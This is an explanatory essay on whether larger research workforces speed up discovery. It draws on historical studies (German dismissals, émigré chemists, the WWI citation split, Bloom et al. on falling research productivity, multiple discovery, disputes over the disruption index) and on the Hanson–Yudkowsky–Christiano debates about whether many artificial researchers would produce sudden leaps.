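*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) used records of all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists who stayed in departments that lost good colleagues did not publish less than those in other departments, even when the people who left were among the best in their subjects. This is evidence against the idea that good colleagues in a department make a scientist more productive. But an early version of the paper reports that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, who might work at another university.

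This result fits the assumption that researchers' discoveries are roughly independent, at least within a department. If the remaining scientists carry on as before, the department loses only the work the dismissed people would have done. Hiring many people at once would likewise add only their own output, with no boost from putting them near each other. However, the result could also come from two effects that cancelled out, if those who stayed lost their colleagues' help but faced less competition for posts, money and journal space.

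The dismissals did harm PhD students, whose later careers depended heavily on the quality of the faculty. Some of the harm to research therefore came later, when those students would have been doing their own.

Waldinger later compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a commentary on that work, frames the comparison as a choice between losing 10% of a department's researchers and losing 10% of its buildings and labs. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) reports that Waldinger found people mattered more for scientific output than physical equipment did. That makes the size of the research pool important, but it doesn't show that output rises faster than the pool.

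### The chemists who reached the United States

By 1944, about 133,000 German Jews had fled Nazi Germany for the United States, including roughly 2,400 academics. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared patenting by American inventors in the research fields of émigré chemists with their patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

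One worry is that chemists went to America because their fields were already about to grow there. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Persecution and Escape*, show that dismissed academics with more professional ties to people who had emigrated in 1933 or 1934 were more likely to emigrate themselves, and that the early émigrés helped others reach the same destinations.

Moser and colleagues therefore also used the fields of all the chemists the Nazis dismissed, whether or not they reached the United States. The Nazis dismissed these chemists because of their ancestry, so the dismissals did not depend on the prospects of their subject in America. This test confirmed a substantial increase.

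Patenting in émigré fields rose by about 31%, enough for inventors to produce in ten years roughly the number of patents that would otherwise have taken thirteen. We can't tell from a patent count whether major inventions became more common. Because a few patents hold so much of the total value, that value could have changed by much more or much less than 31%.

The increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, while the inventors already there did not become more productive. A small group of émigrés thus enlarged the pool by more than their own number. But the recruits might otherwise have invented things in other branches of chemistry. If so, part of the 31% increase was invention that moved from other fields, and the increase in American invention as a whole was smaller.

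The contrast with mathematics may partly reflect how output was measured. According to a Cato Institute brief by the same researchers, patents measure innovation in chemistry well because chemical inventions are exceptionally suited to patent protection. The patent office doesn't limit the number of patents it grants, whereas journals have limited space. Jobs were scarce in both cases, and the brief reports that antisemitism made it hard for the émigrés to find them at American universities.

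### Cutting the links after 1914

The First World War changed scientists' access to each other's work more than it changed their numbers. When the war began, scientists in Britain and France, and later the United States, lost contact with colleagues in Germany and its allies. Foreign journals arrived very late, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the defeated countries. Iaria and colleagues found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to older enemy research did not fall disproportionately, so the main cause was probably that scientists no longer knew about each other's new work.

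Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from what became the enemy side in World War I with scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from home. In the United States, for example, 32% of biochemists' prewar citations to leading research went to work from the enemy side, compared with 6% for biologists. After 1914, American biochemists published about a third fewer papers than expected from the biologists' record. The gap had not closed by 1930.

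War disrupts research in many other ways, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they allowed for deaths and for fighting on a country's own territory. University scientists in the study did not die at an unusual rate during the war.

Access to the best papers mattered most. For the same share of citations, losing access to the top 1% of papers reduced scientists' output more than twice as much as losing access to the top 3%. Output fell by five to fifteen times as many papers among the more productive half of scientists as among the less productive half.

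The rate of output fell and stayed lower, and very large results became rarer too. Scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side produced fewer papers that earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. There was only about one nominated paper for every thousand years of scientists' work, so that part of the evidence rests on few cases.

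Losing contact after 1914 did a lot of harm, but restoring contact with Soviet mathematicians did less good than that would suggest. This is probably because the Soviet opening brought new rivals as well as new ideas, while the 1914 split took ideas away without creating more posts at home. Journal space doesn't explain the difference, because the fall after 1914 also appears in journals from the scientists' own side.

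These results suggest that discoveries depend on each other more than the simple argument from past insights assumes. A larger pool writes more papers that end up in the top 1%, and if everyone can read them, each researcher may become more productive, so output could grow faster than the pool. Even a large pool would lose much of this benefit if it were split into groups that never read each other's work.

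### When a leading scientist dies

Borjas and Doran cite a 2010 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, which found that when an eminent scientist died, their co-authors became much less productive. This fits the German finding that co-authors matter more than nearby colleagues.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the fields of eminent life scientists who died early with the fields of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field. But the number of articles by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 8%. These additional articles drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

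So a field can lose one of its best researchers and gain more important results from others. The authors suggest that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. Adding researchers who all follow the same leader might therefore help less than adding researchers who are free to try something else. The evidence doesn't show that science as a whole gained, because the outsiders might have done equally good work in other fields.

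### Small shocks and unusual migrants

None of these events came close to multiplying the size of a research pool. The Soviet newcomers added about 1% to the number of American mathematicians and about 4% to the country's output of mathematics papers. Migration also only moves researchers between countries, so it did not increase the number of mathematicians worldwide.

Even in the Soviet-strong fields, a 12% share of papers corresponds to the pool growing by about 14%. If the sizes of insights follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 2, this raises the expected size of the year's largest insight by only 7%. Luck causes far more variation than that. Even with no change in the pool, the largest insight in a good year (the top quarter of years) is at least 2.2 times the size of the largest in a bad year (the bottom quarter). People who expect leaps from a vast pool and people who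 don't would both predict no dramatic change here.

Reach is different, because even a few people might make leaps if they could solve problems that nobody else could. Soviet mathematicians had trained in a separate tradition for decades, and the ones who left were exceptional. Before the collapse, those who later moved to the United States had published an average of 18 papers each, compared with eight for those who did not emigrate, and had worked in more fields than most mathematicians. The lack of any clear rise in very highly cited papers is therefore some evidence against leaps from new kinds of human expertise. We can infer little from it about minds that differ from existing researchers far more than Soviet mathematicians differed from American ones.

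Counts of papers and citations may also leave out effects that take decades to appear. Borjas and Doran point out that a correct proof stays correct forever and that even a fairly dull one may become the foundation for something important. Some of the Americans who stopped publishing were young and perhaps at their best. Nobody can know which theorems they would have proved or what later mathematicians would have built on them.

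## What has the long growth of the research workforce done to the pace of discovery?

Slow growth over many decades has enlarged research pools far more than the arrival of the Soviet mathematicians did. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort was rising substantially across many industries while results per researcher fell sharply. Its 2017 working-paper version estimates that research effort in the US economy rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. US productivity growth fell by a little under half over that period, but it would have risen 23-fold if output had grown in proportion to the pool, as the simple argument from past insights assumes.

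### The idea production function

Economists describe such cases with an idea production function, an equation that gives the flow of new ideas from the number of researchers and the ideas already found:

growth of ideas = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

- L is the number of researchers.
- A is the stock of ideas already found. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually infer them from productivity or another measure of performance. The left side of the equation is the percentage growth of A in a year.
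- λ allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much growth. If it is below 1, they produce less than twice as much.
- β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth that a given pool can achieve by 2^β.
- θ is a constant that covers everything else that makes research more or less productive.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and ideas have been growing by 1% a year. If the pool of researchers grows tenfold, the growth rate of ideas rises by a factor of 10^0.75, to about 5.6% a year. If the pool then stays at its new size, the growth rate after t years is g ÷ (1 + βgt), where g is 5.6%.

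| Years after the increase | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| 25 | 5.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Ideas after 50 years, relative to the start | 17 times | 9 times | 2 times |

The immediate gain is the same in all three columns, but when β is 3 it has almost disappeared after 25 years. Kortum's search model is a special case of this equation, with λ equal to 1 and β equal to his tail exponent α. That is why a tenfold pool in his model had such a small long-run effect.

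The equation describes smooth progress, so a larger L can raise the rate of growth but never produce a leap. The equation is useful for estimating the size and duration of a rate increase, but not for determining whether leaps are possible.

### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. To estimate research effort, they divided the research spending of the main chip firms and equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose 18-fold while chips kept improving at about the same rate, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to that rate. Other ways of counting the whole industry's spending gave factors between 8 and 26 instead of 18, and counting only Intel's spending gave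 347.

They made the same calculation for crops, medicine and the whole economy. They measured crop yields and productivity by percentage growth, and medical progress by years of life saved.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Results per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
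| Corn (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Up 5-fold | Down 12-fold |
| Cotton (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
| Breast cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | Up 16-fold | Down 23-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |

Cotton is an exception, but only when the count includes research on herbicides and pesticides. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in more than 85% of the firms they sampled. According to the blog Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar pattern.

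These figures also give rough values of β. If λ is 1, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the measure. For chips that is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. For the four crops that Bloom and colleagues studied, yields grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by 4% or 6% a year, depending on which research they counted, so β is between about 3 and 4. At these values, the next percentage gain becomes about 14% harder when the number of transistors on a chip doubles, and at least six times harder when a crop's yield doubles.

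Research productivity in chip design fell quickly mainly because chips improved so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the massive expansion of chip research may explain the steep decline. A sudden increase in researchers could therefore speed up chip design for much longer than it would speed up plant breeding, even though research productivity is falling in both fields.

The values of β depend on λ. With a λ of 0.75, the 18-fold rise in chip research is worth only a ninefold rise, so harder ideas account for about half as much of the shortfall. The effects of duplication and harder ideas are hard to separate when effort rises steadily for decades. They would look quite different after a sudden increase, because duplication would reduce the gain at once and harder ideas would reduce it later. Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to be lower in the short run, because doubling research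 within a year would bring in less talented people and cause more duplication than doubling it gradually.

The decline also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A researcher today achieves more than 100,000 times as much as one in 1971 if progress is measured by the number of transistors added to a chip each year. Life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years each decade, and Bloom and colleagues measure its growth in years instead of percentages.

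The figures also don't show that individual insights have become smaller. Research productivity is the number of insights per researcher multiplied by their average size, and either could have fallen. If researchers now take 18 times as long to find insights of the same size, a very large pool of researchers would still find large ones.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) linked patents to the records of US firms over 46 years. They found that patents per researcher had risen and that the relationship between patents and firms' growth had been fairly stable. Output had slowed for reasons unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, but the study weakens the case that slow growth across the economy means ideas are scarce. It is less relevant to chips and crops, where Bloom and colleagues measured performance directly.

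### Larger populations and faster growth

The economist Michael Kremer reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and that everyone else can use the idea. A larger population should therefore improve its technology faster. He also assumed that before the industrial era, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. If so, the population should have grown faster as it got larger.

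Estimates of world population going back a million years roughly fit this prediction until the 1960s. Population growth then slowed because people in richer societies had fewer children. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia, the same order as their size. Tasmania had very simple technology, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

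Kremer's evidence is less direct than Bloom and colleagues'. Estimates of ancient populations are very rough, Kremer inferred technology from population instead of measuring it, and the few regions he compared differ in many ways besides size. Eurasia, for example, had more plants and animals suitable for farming. Still, the two studies are compatible, because Kremer's concerns the total rate of progress and Bloom and colleagues' concerns progress per researcher.

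Both patterns can occur at once when better technology supports a larger population. Suppose that doubling technology doubles the population, that λ is 0.75 and that β is 0.5. Each doubling then raises the growth rate of ideas by 19% because twice as many people are producing them, but growth per person falls by 41% because ideas are harder to find.

That example works only if β is smaller than λ. If β had always been 3 or 4, as in modern crop research, progress would have slowed as the population grew. Either the difficulty of finding new ideas rose much more slowly in the distant past, or something besides population growth sped up progress, such as writing or the full-time specialists that Yudkowsky thought so important.

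Kremer's feedback loop broke down when technology stopped increasing the birth rate. The number of researchers kept growing, but mainly because a larger share of people went into research. If the pool grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn ÷ β. With US research effort growing 4.3% a year, a λ of 0.75 and a β of 3, ideas grow about 1.1% a year. As in Kortum's model, a constant rate of progress requires a pool that never stops growing.

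### Finding the same thing twice

The 0.75 used for λ is an assumption. Bloom and colleagues note that economists have not agreed on its value. Kremer considered values above 1, which would mean that researchers make each other more productive. Historical cases of simultaneous discovery provide only weak evidence of how common duplication is.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, somebody will almost certainly combine them. If so, a larger pool of researchers would make the same discoveries sooner.

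The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that many discoveries with one known discoverer would have had several if rivals had not dropped their work when they heard about the result. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of multiple discovery in detail. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price then showed that chance could explain most of the pattern, by imagining 1,000 blindfolded men reaching at random for 1,000 apples on a tree.

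| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |

If 1,000 men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, about 368 apples are chosen by nobody, another 368 by exactly one man, and the rest by two or more. Similarly, several people might make the same discovery without it being inevitable. The psychologist Dean Simonton later found that a similar chance model fitted a longer list of 579 multiple discoveries.

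If Price's orchard resembles science, duplication is already considerable. The thousand men find only 632 different apples, and another hundred men would find about 35 more. A 10% larger pool would therefore raise output by 5.5%, which corresponds to a λ of just under 0.6. Ten thousand men would find nearly all the apples, so a tenfold pool would achieve only 1.6 times as much that season. After that, output would depend on how fast new apples ripened. In research, new discoveries may become possible sooner when earlier ones are made sooner.

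But the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Merton and Barber were looking for multiple discoveries, so their data leave out discoveries made by only one person and potential discoveries that nobody made. Price had to guess those numbers, and other guesses imply quite different amounts of duplication. Merton and Barber also found more discoveries made independently by five or more people than would be expected by chance. It is often unclear whether two discoveries are the same. Gauss, and later Cooley and Tukey, could count as independent discoverers of the fast Fourier transform, but they worked 160 years apart, so crowding hardly explains the overlap.

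Modern databases let researchers identify races between research teams without relying on famous cases. In *Scooped!* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied teams working out the structure of the same protein at the same time. The losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish their results than the winners. Counts of papers can therefore include a lot of duplicated work, though a second team's result is also a useful check on the first.

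### Attention in large fields

Duplication lowers the number of discoveries per researcher. A larger field might also have trouble recognising its most important new work, as Johan Chu and James Evans argued in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They compared years in which a field published few papers with years in which it published many. When a field published more, its most-cited papers tended to stay the most cited, and new papers were less likely to join them. Chu and Evans suggested that people who cannot read everything fall back on work that their colleagues already know.

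*Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist with more than fifty years in the field, cites an analysis of 90 million papers and reports that the number of papers published in most disciplines has grown about 16-fold in fifty years. Its author finds that the flood of information makes established ideas harder to challenge in immunology too.

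However, *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) reports that the share of papers with no citations in their first two years has fallen steadily in every discipline, even as the number of papers has grown exponentially. This may be partly because papers now cite more references on average. Both findings could be true if new papers easily attract a few readers but rarely displace classics.

Slow turnover among leading papers isn't direct evidence of smaller discoveries. Fields usually grow as they age, and an old field may keep citing the same papers because they describe standard methods. But if Chu and Evans are right about attention, a much larger pool could make a large discovery and take years to notice it. The measured jump would then come later than the discovery and understate its size.

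Larger fields seem to produce more important papers in total, but not in proportion to their size. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) counts papers that opened gaps in a field's knowledge. Medicine had 35,840 of them, more than biology or computer science, but they made up only 0.47% of its papers. Medicine published three times as many papers as computer science but had only 29% more that opened gaps. Differences between the subjects may partly explain this, because the physical and biological sciences tend to fill gaps quickly, which makes the gaps harder to observe.

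### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

A related dispute is about whether new papers replace earlier work or build on it. The usual measure is the CD index (consolidation–disruption), which Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, define as follows:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 30, B is 10 and R is 60 over five years, the score is (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10 + 60), or 0.2. A score of 1 means that all the later papers cite the paper and none of its references, and −1 means that they all cite the paper along with at least one of its references.

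In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Larger teams were more likely to build on existing work, while smaller teams were more likely to disrupt it. Because teams have grown along with the workforce, this might help explain why more researchers haven't produced more upheavals. But a larger pool of researchers doesn't have to work in larger teams. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) predicts that AI could first enlarge teams and then shrink them, with mathematics among the first fields where teams shrink. He found no detectable change due to AI through 2025.

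Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become much less disruptive. On their measure, the average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and in the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to about zero.

Holst and colleagues traced most of this fall to papers whose database entries listed no references. For such a paper B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. A bug in Park, Leahey and Funk's plotting software left 972,161 papers with this score out of their histograms, although their averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. For patents it shrank substantially. They also checked 100 papers that a different database, SciSciNet, listed as having no references, and found that 93 of them had some. On this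 view, the average fell mainly because databases became better at recording references.

Park, Leahey and Funk, who wrote the original study, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They agreed that references were often missing from SciSciNet but argued that their own data were much better. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the original study's source, and 45 of those had their references recorded there. The original study had excluded the other three. SciSciNet also contained millions of editorials, letters and reviews, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides. Some breakthrough papers cite no earlier work, so removing every paper with no recorded references discards some of the papers the index is supposed to detect.

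When Park and colleagues used the critics' own statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references, disruptiveness still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They note that this is about the difference between an average paper (0.040) and one that won a Nobel Prize (0.131). But that difference is small on an index that runs from −1 to 1, so the index does little to separate Nobel-winning work from the rest. In the physical sciences, the adjusted fall is much smaller than the original one, although the model also corrects for other changes in how people cite.

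A small minority of papers also strongly affects the average. Park and colleagues report that 4.3% of papers in the Web of Science score exactly 1. If the average of 0.040 describes the same collection, these papers account for all of it and the rest average roughly zero.

*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on 12 August 2026. In their preprint's title, the critics had called data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but in the published title they wrote only that the errors "can partially drive" it. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of the critics work, still reports that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but adds that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, maintains that the decline is large. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) take neither side and say the exchange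 hasn't settled the debate. They note that Park and colleagues were not allowed to share the Web of Science data, which made the results much harder for others to check.

Other objections would remain even with perfect data. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that longer reference lists distort both the trend and the apparent effect of team size. If each paper cites more earlier work, later papers are more likely to share one of its references by coincidence, which increases B and R. After adjusting for such changes, they found almost no trend between 1995 and 2015. Their critics reply that most of the fall had happened before 1995. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index as a measure of innovation altogether.

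*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of such trends, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors. Many of the studies use versions of the same index, so their results aren't all independent, but some rely on the text of patents or on how often firms displace their competitors. Others found declines in disruptiveness among mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. The decline may be real, or early works in almost any collection may score highly because they have few predecessors.

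Li and colleagues (2025) found that, among 41 million papers, the share with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same. If the additional researchers' papers had been as likely to be highly disruptive as earlier ones, that number should have grown with the literature. Perhaps the additional papers were mostly minor, or perhaps readers can abandon only so many old approaches in a year. In the second case, the number would stay flat however large the best discoveries were.

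The causes of any decline matter more for a future research pool than the trend itself. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and their co-authors followed 12.5 million scientists and found that the scientists' work became less disruptive as they aged, according to Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*. Adding many newcomers would help if age is the main problem, but would make the decline worse if the problem is the size of the field. Wu and colleagues list exceptions that count against a simple effect of size. One study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, when the field was growing very fast, although another found a decline in AI patents over the past two decades.

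## Would many cheap artificial researchers act like many more human ones?

The historical record covers only human researchers, so the argument from past insights assumes that artificial researchers would make discoveries of the same sizes as humans do, and that what one copy of a system finds would be independent of what other copies find or miss. People who expect leaps usually dispute the first assumption, but the second may be weaker.

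### How artificial minds could differ

In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky published, Shulman argued that a workforce of emulated brains would not resemble a large human one. Its owner could copy the best researchers instead of hiring average ones. The owner could also have one emulation study an unfamiliar subject at high speed, then copy that emulation to get a thousand experts. The owner could soon have the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns.

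Shulman described the feedback in symbols:

yearly growth of s = h × e(s)

Here s is the stock of knowledge, in researcher-years spent on improving emulations, and h is the amount of hardware. The efficiency e is the number of researchers each unit of hardware can run, and it rises with s. Suppose a project has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years, its hardware runs 1,000 researchers, and doubling s doubles e. The stock of knowledge then doubles about every eight months, or about every six hours with a thousand times as much hardware. Shulman thought that a very large workforce would overcome diminishing returns, though they might cancel out the gains of a small one.

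Faster thinking can also shorten work that adding researchers can't. Suppose a proof takes ten years of thought because each step depends on the one before. A thousand mathematicians could hardly shorten that, but one mind running a thousand times as fast would finish in under four days. If conjectures stay open because their solutions need a long chain of new tools, faster minds would help much more than additional ones.

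Yudkowsky expected the largest gains to come from AI systems enlarging their own brains and redesigning their own software. He thought this would raise their abilities much more sharply than running faster, let alone becoming more numerous. He also thought that people waste nearly all their effort on false leads and silly ideas, so correcting the visible flaws in human thinking would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell anyone how to build a car. He added that economists already have detailed models of how products improve, and that these could cover the parts of an artificial mind. The two men disagreed about how easily such parts can be improved and how much improving them raises a mind's productivity.

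Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about which past events to compare with AI. Yudkowsky wanted to include the origins of life and human minds, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept that choice. Both events were enormous, but we can't learn much from two cases about how often such events happen, and neither was a research discovery.

### What ship sizes can tell us

Rob Bensinger raised a more general objection to historical samples during a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He imagined one universe where an undiscovered algorithm could reason about science as well as a person does, without vast computing power, and another where no such algorithm exists. He saw no reason why ship sizes or bridge lengths should jump more often in the first. If they wouldn't, records of ships and bridges can't help us work out which universe we live in.

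Yudkowsky agreed strongly. He compared using such records to measuring, near the dawn of humanity, how high various species fly in order to calculate how surprising it would be if one left the atmosphere.

Those who replied looked for something that ships and AI have in common. Bensinger himself suggested it might be how tractable the world is. If nature's principles were easy to understand and exploit, we should see huge breakthroughs in many fields, and we mostly don't. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found this somewhat convincing and added that fields also resemble each other in how competitive innovation is. Ajeya Cotra, who was defending Christiano's position, said the historical studies address how often somebody finds an idea that greatly improves a technology many people are already trying to improve. That question applies to AI whether or not AI resembles the technologies studied.

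Shulman gave the most detailed reply. He argued that the ideas people have already explored, including those in computer science, are not so lumpy that averages become unreliable when thousands or millions of people contribute. He expected AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI systems worked on AI. But he saw no need to assume an unprecedented algorithm too, and thought that any forecast that assumed one should be given a much lower probability. Shulman and Yudkowsky both think that artificial researchers would be very unlike human ones, but only Yudkowsky concludes that the record of past insights is nearly irrelevant.

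Bensinger's objection works well against evidence from ships, but less well against evidence from algorithms. If algorithms that gave a millionfold speedup were common, some should have turned up in the history of algorithms, and on large enough problems some did. That history is therefore better evidence than bridge lengths. But it includes only what humans found, so it can't show how many insights there are that no human could have reached.

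### Whether slightly worse versions come first

Christiano's case for gradual progress starts from the idea that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. The slightly worse AI would already be transforming the world, so the better one would arrive during great upheaval, when nearly everyone was probably already alarmed. If this holds for research, the first AI system that could double a field's output would follow one that had raised it by about 80%.

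In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that precursors exist but denied that they must have nearly as much effect as what follows them. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was close to that point but did almost nothing. AlphaGo added few new ideas to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. No earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans, yet they have had nowhere near a tenth of the impact.

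Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will be trying to make AI useful, and features that people work hard to improve tend to improve steadily. AI Impacts makes much the same point and adds that humans may owe their success less to superior individual minds than to language and other ways of sharing innovations. Yudkowsky responds that the human case still shows that a fairly small change to a brain can open up a huge range of new abilities, whether or not evolution selected for them.

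In mathematics, small improvements in reliability can have large effects. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and an AI system fails if it gets any of them wrong. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.6% of such proofs. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. Christiano could point out that the 99% system still comes between the other two. Whether anyone sees a jump depends on how much reliability improves from one release to the next, and on whether the system can catch its own mistakes.

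### Crowded fields

Christiano also expects jumps to shrink as fields become more crowded. In the discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he counted something as an innovation if it took little work to find compared with the work already done on the problem. He said he would be surprised if one clever innovation now helped more than quadrupling computing power, and that in later years even smaller jumps would surprise him.

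Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design that modern language models use. Christiano checked the original paper, which seemed to show that the transformer could match earlier systems with about a hundredth of the computing power in English–German translation and about a tenth in English–French. The English–German figure surprised him enough that he wanted to investigate it further. He also accepted that transformers and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, counted against his view, but these were two cases among many. He guessed that the largest gains in machine translation were already less than tenfold, and that the largest gains in the most economically important tasks would be less than twofold by the time AI could transform the economy.

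Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how to count past insights. Yudkowsky regarded the discovery of how to train very deep neural networks as one big insight. Christiano listed several techniques that had each helped, many from different places, and called them an accumulation of small insights. Yudkowsky expected that human-level AI would need at least one more big insight and perhaps as many as four. Without an agreed way to tell one big insight from several small ones, it would be hard to say afterwards who had been right.

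Christiano's rule has an important exception when the research pool grows suddenly. He said he wouldn't be surprised if a team as large as all previous efforts put together completely dominated a field. If 500 mathematicians had worked on a subject for 40 years, a million artificial researchers of the same ability would match their 20,000 researcher-years in about a week. His argument against jumps is therefore weakest for small fields of mathematics, though the jump would come from a huge amount of work rather than one clever idea.

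A sudden jump would also require the million researchers to arrive all at once. AI Impacts doubts that copying would cause this, because new copies usually replace slightly worse versions, as when people install a better audio player. Nearly every product takes much more effort to design than to reproduce, so if easy copying caused sudden jumps, we would see them everywhere.

How well this comparison works depends on how much research the older copies could do. If a million copies of the old system each did 90% as much research as a copy of the new one, replacing them all overnight would raise the copies' total output by 11%. If the old copies did only 1% as much, output would rise a hundredfold. AI Impacts accepts that if human-level software appeared suddenly, it might spread over a great deal of hardware very fast, but it would then count the software, not the copying, as the discontinuity.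 The argument therefore cannot rule out a jump in research, which would depend on how much better each new system is than the last.

### Better minds or more of them

If every insight in a field were twice as large, the year's largest insight would be twice as large too, whatever the distribution of sizes. With a Pareto distribution and a tail exponent of 2, getting the same increase by only adding researchers would take four times as many. With an exponential distribution, a field that starts with 100 insights a year would need about 180 times as many. Extra researchers are therefore least able to replace extra quality in fields where very large insights are rarest, which are also the fields where the historical case against leaps looks strongest.

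Human mathematicians provide some evidence that quality matters. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) compared contestants' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, with their later work. The study followed thousands of teenagers who had competed between 1981 and 2000, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018). Each extra point was associated with a higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, becoming heavily cited, and winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject.

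In a 2018 working paper, Agarwal and Gaulé wrote that exceptionally talented teenagers go on to have an "irreplaceable" ability to create new ideas. In the published abstract, they wrote only that such people are especially capable of advancing the frontier of knowledge. The stronger wording implies that no number of ordinary mathematicians could do the same work, but better careers alone don't show this. The exceptionally talented might solve problems that others can't, or they might produce ordinary results faster, in which case enough ordinary mathematicians could replace them.

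The study also shows how much a researcher's output depends on things other than talent. Contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. Artificial researchers would not be held back by their country of birth, and once an owner had trained one copy well, all the others would have the same training. If the world makes poor use of its best human minds, a pool of well-equipped copies could achieve more than its size suggests.

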